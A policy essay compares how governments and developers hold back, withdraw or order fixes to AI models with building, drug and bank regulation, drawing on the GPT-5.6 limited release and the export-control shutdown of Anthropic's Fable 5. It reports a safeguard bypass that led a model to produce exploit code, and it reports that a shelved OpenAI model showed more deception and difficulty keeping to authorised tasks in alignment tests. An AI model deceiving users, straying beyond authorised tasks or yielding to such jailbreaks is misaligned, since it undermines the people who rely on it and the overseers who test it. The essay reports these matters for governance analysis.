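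Under Gateway 2, in force since October 2023, the developer of a residential building, hospital or care home at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must show the Building Safety Regulator how the design will meet the building regulations. Starting work without approval is a crime. The regulator has a legal deadline of 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, but the developer can agree to extend it. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer still can't start work but can ask the Secretary of State to decide instead, though few would want to make their case again to another official.

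The regulator missed those limits by a wide margin. In 2025, approval of a new tower commonly took eight months or more, and longer in London, while tens of thousands of planned homes were delayed. In its December 2025 report, *The Building Safety Regulator: Building a better regulator*, a House of Lords committee supported the purpose of the regime but found the delays unacceptable.

The regulator was partly right to blame poor applications. Well over half failed to meet the requirements at one stage, some because they didn't explain basic matters of fire safety or structure. Developers replied that nobody had told them clearly what a good application looked like, and that different reviewers asked for different things. Both complaints can be true. The failure rate doesn't measure how many of the buildings would have been dangerous, because a safe design with missing drawings also fails.

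A shortage of specialists made all of this worse. Each application needed a team with a building inspector and often a fire engineer and a structural engineer, and the regulator borrowed many of these people from local councils, fire services and private firms. England was short of them even before the new system began. The regulator charged fees for its work, as the FDA does, but the money could not quickly increase the number of trained fire engineers. Small jobs, such as alterations to a single flat, also took up the same specialists' time.

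The delays harmed safety in one respect. Owners who wanted to strip dangerous cladding from existing towers also needed Gateway 2 approval, so some residents had to live longer with the hazard that had led Parliament to create the system. The same could happen with AI if a developer needed approval for an update that blocked a jailbreak. Safety fixes should probably be exempt from a hold or reviewed first.

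In the summer of 2025 the government appointed new leaders to the regulator and promised more than 100 extra staff. The regulator began to bring specialists in-house, with a team that aimed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks. In January 2026 it became a separate body, having previously been part of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency. Its figures from around that time showed that it was deciding new applications much closer to the legal time limit, but older cases and cladding repairs were still slow. The approval rule had not changed, so the improvement suggests that staffing and organisation caused a good part of the delay.

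Delays from an understaffed approval system would hurt AI developers more than they hurt builders. A tower is still worth building after a nine-month wait, but a model might have no market left by then, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between June and November 2026. The American testing centre's small budget leaves it poorly placed to run such a system.

### Thirty days under Order 14409

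The early access that Executive Order 14409 offers the government also has a 30-day window, but it only slightly resembles the FDA's system. The order's text in the Federal Register does not provide for a hold when the window ends, or for any other consequence if the testers find something alarming. It also gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

The length of the access period was one of the main points in dispute. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version President Trump signed 12 days later cut the period from 90 days to 30. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called this "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without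 delaying their releases. They can avoid a delay only if they hand over a model while they are still finishing it.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework meant to supply the details. The White House kept the finished version private, although the order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes models with published weights. Various officials take part in a review, and no single office is in charge.

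Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to their finished form. That makes the tests more realistic, since late training and new safeguards can change the results. But it also means that evaluators report problems when the developer has announced a release date and customers are waiting, which makes Sacks's argument that the review need not delay anything harder to defend.

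Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. On 1 September, a non-profit group sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October.

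### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government obtained something much like a hold before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House offices for cyber security and science policy asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

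On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

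Nobody has published a finding that would explain the request. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell below the "critical" level for cyber ability in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model. It had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. CAISI may have found something that OpenAI missed, or officials may just have wanted more time with a model clearly stronger than the last one.

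CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, that the administration had then given a "green light" for general release. A White House official rejected the phrase and insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

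Thirteen days is short compared with delays in drug trials or the construction of tall buildings, and about 20 companies had access to the model throughout. If the changes fixed serious weaknesses, the delay was well worthwhile for the public. But outsiders can't check whether they did, because they don't know what the concern was or how it was addressed. OpenAI also said that one aim of the preview was to see whether safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. The preview would have been better at showing that than at showing whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

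### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licence is an approval rule with legal force, and Order 14409 includes an express statement that it does not create one. The argument that the United States has one anyway depends on what a developer could expect if it refused a request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system and bases its case on a series of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls that forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned an open launch, agreed to restrict its own. The think tank considers the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every later developer.

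That is plausible, but OpenAI's stated reason was that a short preview was the surest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI could have believed this and also feared export controls.

Tillipman's argument is in some ways stronger because it does not need a threat. The large developers sell to the federal government or want to. An agency could rate a supplier higher if its model had been through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a requirement for selling to them, and was only later written into statute. Main contractors can also pass their obligations down to their suppliers, so a developer might face the government's terms without signing a government contract. *New AI Executive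 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, identifies no penalty for staying out but warns of a possible disadvantage in winning contracts. These are predictions, and neither piece shows that an agency has yet made the review a condition of a purchase.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually opposes regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Kristian Stout was more favourable in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics. He praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing and keeping the review voluntary, but warned that it could turn into gatekeeping that favours established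 companies.

The administration and its supporters reply that companies keep the final decision. The White House official who objected to "green light" also told Axios that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The White House science office said it was not overseeing all new models, and Sacks understood the order to apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to routine updates. Altman thought the order itself "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

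This reply has some legal support. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute allowing mandatory permits, and expects courts to block any attempt to impose them without one. A developer could therefore decline the review, release its model and have a good legal case if officials claimed that it needed their permission. It might still lose contracts, or officials might use a different power, such as export control. Winning in court months later would help little if the model was already out of date. OpenAI cooperated, so its example doesn't show what would have happened to a company that refused.

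The legal position therefore falls short of licensing, but "voluntary" poorly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. The government got a hold by asking for one, and OpenAI had fewer protections than a drug company has under a clinical hold. The drug company knows the permitted grounds in advance, gets the reasons in writing and has a date by which the FDA must answer. The FDA also keeps a good deal secret, and often isn't allowed to confirm that a company has applied to run a trial. But its rules are public, so a company can tell whether the agency is following them.

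### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had itself decided to shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

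This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a launch because of a safety test. The repairs of 2025 had not required a delay. OpenAI had the staff and access to judge the problem without waiting for anyone else, and it bore the direct cost of the delay. It also gave at least a general reason in public, while the government gave none for restricting GPT-5.6.

But OpenAI had written the standard, run the tests and decided what to disclose, and it could have lowered the standard if a competitor had been about to launch. A company with less money or a weaker safety team might have released the same model. Order 14409 would not necessarily have stopped the release, because the order's benchmarks measure cyber ability, and a model can deceive its users without being unusually good at hacking. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released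 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, so shelving the earlier model delayed OpenAI by weeks. It is unclear whether the company would accept a delay of several months for the same reason.

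## Withdrawing a model that is already in use

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without taking anything away from its customers, because none of them had it yet. Customers who already use a model have more to lose, so withdrawing a model by mistake usually does more damage than holding back a release by mistake. The US government first forced the withdrawal of a widely used AI model in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for more than two weeks.

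### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to find and repair security holes under a programme called Project Glasswing.

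At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, describes the terms. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not permanent residents of the United States. Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

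A second letter, on 26 June, allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again and restored access for foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls.

The letters and Anthropic's statements document these events, but what happened the day before the first letter is much less certain, because most accounts of it come from unnamed people on both sides of the dispute. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday evening about a way its researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a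 call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

David Sacks gave the government's version under his own name on X, writing that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026), is a second-hand account of what Sacks believed after talking to people inside and outside government. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that there had been any refusal. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been away at a wellness retreat.

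Other reports suggest that the bypass was not the only reason. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relayed a *Washington Post* report that the conflict began on 2 June, when Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order.

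### How serious the bypass was

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams use such demonstrations to see what they need to repair. Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

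Anthropic tested that by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already get. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on something more dangerous if the researchers had continued. Anthropic also chose and ran the tests itself while it was trying to get its product back into use.

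Two outside experts broadly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

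The government still had reasonable grounds for worry. As the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out, Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. The public's protection therefore depended on those safeguards, and an official who learns on Thursday night that somebody has got past them can't know by Friday how much further the technique goes. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that every developer's safeguards have narrow holes. It argued that if a narrow hole justified a recall, nobody could release a new model. Uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days while somebody repeated Amazon's test on other models, but it does little to justify 18 days, since the comparison with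 weaker models was available almost from the start.

It is still unclear who in government judged how serious the finding was. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that function belonged to another part of the department and named CAISI.

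The public can't read any such analysis. On the day of the second letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) published his request that the White House let CAISI release its research, after reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The order is hard to explain if the centre had reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June. If it did so only afterwards, it is still unclear from Kessler's answer what the department relied on when it acted.

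### The law behind the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something that did not previously require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign national.

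Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation also allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of something reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence. But that concern is a reason to keep the models from those services, and the order also kept them from ordinary users such as Canadian accountants.

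It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

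Commerce could reply that foreigners can partly copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reply weak because the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and thinks dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. But he thinks a ban on all foreign use would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which is what the two sides disputed.

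No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada that relied on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The department can therefore send another such letter while the legal questions remain unresolved.

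### What Anthropic had to do to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so outsiders can't compare that drawback with the benefit. Users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about the bypass, the new classifier mostly stops work that defenders do every day.

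Lutnick decided both when the order started and when it ended. In the letter of 26 June, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and found that appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners. He also kept the right to change the licence rules if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The final terms required much more than fixing one flaw. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* relays that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The company also offered earlier access to its models, as well as staff and computing power for government research.

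These may all be good things for a developer to do. But an emergency order ought to end when the emergency does, and officials who can keep a product off the market have a lot of leverage to ask for other things. Kessler was fairly open about this at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer strengthens the Center for American Progress's view that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers, because the official in charge of export controls described it in much the same way.

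### How a drug leaves the market

American drug law has a slow and a fast route for withdrawing a drug. The slow route can take a very long time, as it did with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in 2011 on condition that a larger trial confirm the benefit. That trial followed about 1,700 women, and its results in 2019 showed no benefit.

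In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval of Makena. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which the agency held two years later. The agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. In March 2023 the company offered to stop selling it but wanted several months to wind down, and in April the FDA withdrew the approval with immediate effect. Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout those two and a half years. The procedure, reserved for drugs with accelerated approval, was meant to be quicker than the ordinary one. Congress simplified it in December 2022.

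The hearing let the company challenge the evidence in public, and by the end few people could doubt the reasons for the decision. The delay was tolerable because the main complaint against Makena was that it did not work. If a drug is killing people, the health secretary can legally suspend its approval at once on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary must make that decision personally, and the manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing.

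A health secretary has used the power only once, in 1977. Phenformin, a diabetes drug, could cause a lethal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA's advisers had recommended removing it the year before, and the agency had already begun an ordinary withdrawal. Joseph Califano, the secretary, considered how much severe harm was likely before that process finished, what would happen to patients who suddenly lost the drug, and whether a milder measure would protect people well enough. He then ordered the suspension but gave doctors up to 90 days to move their patients to other treatments.

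The power is rarely used, partly because manufacturers usually stop selling a drug when the FDA asks, knowing that lawsuits will follow if they don't. Anthropic got a similar request but thought the finding was wrong. Under a rule like the one for drugs, the Commerce Secretary could still have acted that Friday, but he would have had to make a formal finding of hazard. Anthropic could then have answered it at a prompt hearing, probably with the comparison to weaker models that it published on 30 June.

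### Orders that act first

Building officials use emergency powers much more often. Many American cities base their rules on model codes written by the International Code Council, an association of building-safety professionals. Under these codes, an official who finds dangerous or illegal construction can order the builders to stop work immediately. If a building is in imminent danger of collapse, the official can order everyone out. An appeal to the appeals board normally suspends an official's order until the board has heard it, but when the danger is imminent, the owner must obey first and appeal afterwards.

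The Supreme Court accepted this sequence in 1908, when it ruled that Chicago could destroy a cold-storage company's allegedly rotten poultry without first holding a hearing, because the company could sue later and recover its losses if the poultry had been sound.

On 2 July 2021, eight days after the building collapse at Surfside, North Miami Beach used its emergency power to order the residents of Crestview Towers, a block of 156 flats, to leave that day. The owners' association had just given the city an engineer's report, dated January, that found the building structurally and electrically unsafe. The order was easy to defend while crews were still searching the rubble a few miles away. But a year later, many of the residents were still living elsewhere while the repairs and the arguments about them went on. Even when an emergency order is right at first, someone needs to review it at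 fixed intervals to see whether a narrower one would now be enough.

The order against Anthropic worked as fast as a vacate order but lacked some of the protections that building owners get. Under the model building code, a stop-work order must state the reason for it and the conditions for resuming work. Lutnick gave no reason. Six days later, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress were still asking him for the evidence and for the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the government had measured other companies' models against the same standard. A building inspector has also usually seen the damage firsthand, whereas on the public record, Commerce acted within a day of hearing about another company's test, and nobody has shown that government testers repeated it first.

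### Customers who depend on the model

Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days on the market, so few customers could have rebuilt their businesses around it. Even so, Legion claimed that every day without the model disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion is suing, so it has a reason to emphasize its losses. But withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would probably disrupt thousands of firms, including some hospitals and utilities.

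Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that some software switches to a developer's newest model automatically. A sales tool or coding assistant could stop working even though nobody at the company had chosen the model. The law firm added that companies moving to Opus 4.8 might need to recheck their contracts and data rules and test the new model's performance. Anthropic's customers had no notice, unlike patients coming off phenformin, who had up to 90 days to change treatment.

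The shutdown also affected countries that had no say in it. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. After the models returned, an executive at the software-security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security chiefs around the world were now wary of relying on models that could vanish (*Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*).

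Customers who respond to a withdrawal by keeping a second supplier ready will be hurt less by the next one. But if they move to models they can run on their own machines, no government will be able to withdraw those models.

### Narrowing access instead of ending it

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change what the model will do, or who may use it, for everyone on the same day, whereas a drug regulator can't remove one side effect from pills people already have at home. The developer can restore access just as quickly. This makes a short suspension less disruptive than a drug recall and gives officials less excuse for letting a suspension last longer than necessary.

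*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The mildest response is to patch the vulnerability. For more severe jailbreaks, a developer can rebuild the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people whose identity it has checked, or, as a last resort, cut off public access.

The government went through roughly these options in reverse. It began with an order that shut out everyone, then allowed vetted organisations back, and finally accepted a patch. This was partly an unintended result of the law it chose. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check and which has little to do with whether somebody is a criminal. An order to switch off Fable 5's help with security work, while still letting people use it to draft letters and summarise documents, would have dealt with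 the reported danger with much less disruption. If Sacks's account is right, officials may have asked for something like that before they sent the letter, but the letter did not include that option.

Drug companies have narrowed access similarly, though more slowly. In February 2005 Biogen suspended sales of Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Sales resumed in June 2006 under a programme that registered every prescriber and patient and checked patients for signs of the infection. For people with few other options, the benefit was worth the remaining risk. Mythos 5's return to vetted organisations follows the same reasoning, since people who defend a power grid gain more from a hacking model than most users do and are less likely to misuse it.

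For the invented company Harrow, the best emergency measure might be to keep its 400 business customers online but use a classifier to block anything that resembles work on computer networks. The few customers who use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems could apply to get that function back. This only works if the classifier can recognise such work even when someone disguises it. If testers keep getting past it, Harrow has to shut the model off.

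### Weights that nobody can call back

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy, and the developer can't switch that copy off, monitor its use or add new safeguards to it. Owners can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards it came with.

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files put copies back online. The model wasn't especially dangerous, so the mistake did little harm, but people would repost a dangerous model in the same way.

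Export law would be little help. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as serial numbers that inspectors can trace. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic, which had kept its weights private, could plausibly have relied on this exemption, and the developer of a freely downloadable model would have a much stronger claim.

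Authorities could still ask websites to delete the model's files and cloud companies to stop renting it out. That would stop some casual users, though probably not a criminal group that has its own computers and a saved copy. The EU's legal power to withdraw a model from its market has the same limit. A regulator that wants to keep criminals from getting a dangerous open-weight model has to act before the developer publishes it, yet the White House's testing framework doesn't cover such models. After publication, the most useful response is to protect the likely targets, and defenders can use the same model to find the weaknesses that attackers will look for.

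## Ordering the developer to fix the problem

Ordering a developer to fix a model lets customers keep using it during the repair. AI developers have received few such orders so far. American bank supervisors routinely order banks to fix problems, and their records show what tends to happen when a bank delays or its supervisor is slow to press for the fix.

### From an examiner's finding to a closed bank

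Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve (the central bank), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners read loan files, question managers and check the calculations behind a bank's own estimates of risk. At the largest banks, they do this all year.

When examiners find a significant weakness, they usually write it up as a "matter requiring attention". The bank has to reply with a plan and a date for finishing the work. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent grade, the "matter requiring immediate attention". Neither is an order that a court would enforce, but banks mostly comply, because open findings can lead to a worse rating from the examiners. The agencies keep these ratings secret, but a bad one raises the price of deposit insurance and can stop a bank from buying a competitor.

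If the bank doesn't do the work, the agency can ask its directors to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is still informal and normally unpublished. A formal agreement is a published contract, and the agency can fine a bank that breaks it. A consent order is stronger still because a federal court can enforce it. Banks usually accept one without admitting anything. If a bank refuses, the agency can bring charges before an administrative judge and impose much the same terms after a hearing. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in court. The authority that granted the bank's charter can also close the bank and hand it to the FDIC. An agency doesn't have to take these steps in order.

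The best-known recent order applied to Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve told the bank to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, and barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had done so and outside reviewers had assessed the work. The cap stayed in place until June 2025. That is a long time for a repair, but customers kept their accounts throughout, and the cap gave the bank a financial reason to finish. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep its existing customers but bar it from adding new ones until the fix passes a test.

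### Prompt corrective action

In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which takes effect automatically depending on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything it had and paid its debts. Regulators measure it in several ways, including as a share of the bank's total assets and as a share of its assets weighted by risk.

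| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | or under 4% | The bank must file a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
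| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | or under 3% | The regulator must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | A receiver or conservator normally takes over within 90 days |

The 90-day limit has exceptions, which need the FDIC's agreement. Even so, the law greatly reduced a regulator's freedom to wait.

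Between 2008 and 2010, 322 insured banks failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed prompt corrective action in 2011 and found that every bank that went through it because of low capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from banks that failed without going through it. This comparison is a little unfair to the system because it leaves out banks that raised capital after a warning and survived. But the law had failed at one of its main aims, which was to close banks before they cost the fund much.

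Capital was a slow trigger, because a bank can make reckless property loans for years and report healthy capital until the borrowers stop paying. Examiners had often recognised the risky lending well before capital ratios fell. GAO suggested adding an earlier trigger, such as the quality of the bank's loans or their concentration in one kind of business.

A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to adjust the number being compared with it. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, needed $18 million more capital to count as well capitalised at the end of March 2008. Its parent company paid the money in May, and an official at its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the bank record it as if it had arrived in March. IndyMac failed that July, which cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

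An automatic trigger for AI would need a measure that shows danger early and is hard to manipulate. The number of real attacks carried out with a model would show it late, as capital does for banks. Test scores come earlier, but a developer could train its model to get a safe score on a known test, much as IndyMac backdated a payment to meet a known cutoff date.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money and deposited it, mostly in sums above the insured limit of $250,000. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were trying to take out about $100 billion more when California's regulator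 closed the bank on 10 March.

Prompt corrective action played no part at Silicon Valley Bank because the bank still counted as well capitalised. At the end of 2022, it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it intended to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its equity, but accounting rules allowed it to leave those losses out of its capital.

Ordinary supervision had found many problems at SVB. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve review that Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published in April 2023. In November 2021 examiners had issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to come up with cash. In May 2022 they added three about the board, risk management and internal audit. They cut the bank's ratings that August and began to draft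 a memorandum of understanding. They were still working on it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

Sixteen months after the liquidity findings, the Federal Reserve had not completed even an informal agreement, let alone a court-enforceable order, though it had the legal power to do much more. Barr's review partly attributed the delay to how the supervisors worked. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. SVB had also grown so fast that it moved to a different supervisory team, with long transition periods before stricter rules applied. Its ratings had stayed satisfactory until mid-2022, which made a sudden escalation harder to justify.

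Barr was criticising his predecessor's policies, and Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a review led by one board member was too limited. But auditors from outside the supervision staff reached similar conclusions about the slow response. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in September 2023 that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth, and put the loss to the insurance fund at about $16 billion. In 2024 GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked clear criteria for when to escalate. GAO recommended that Congress consider triggers for early action based on unsafe practices as well as capital.

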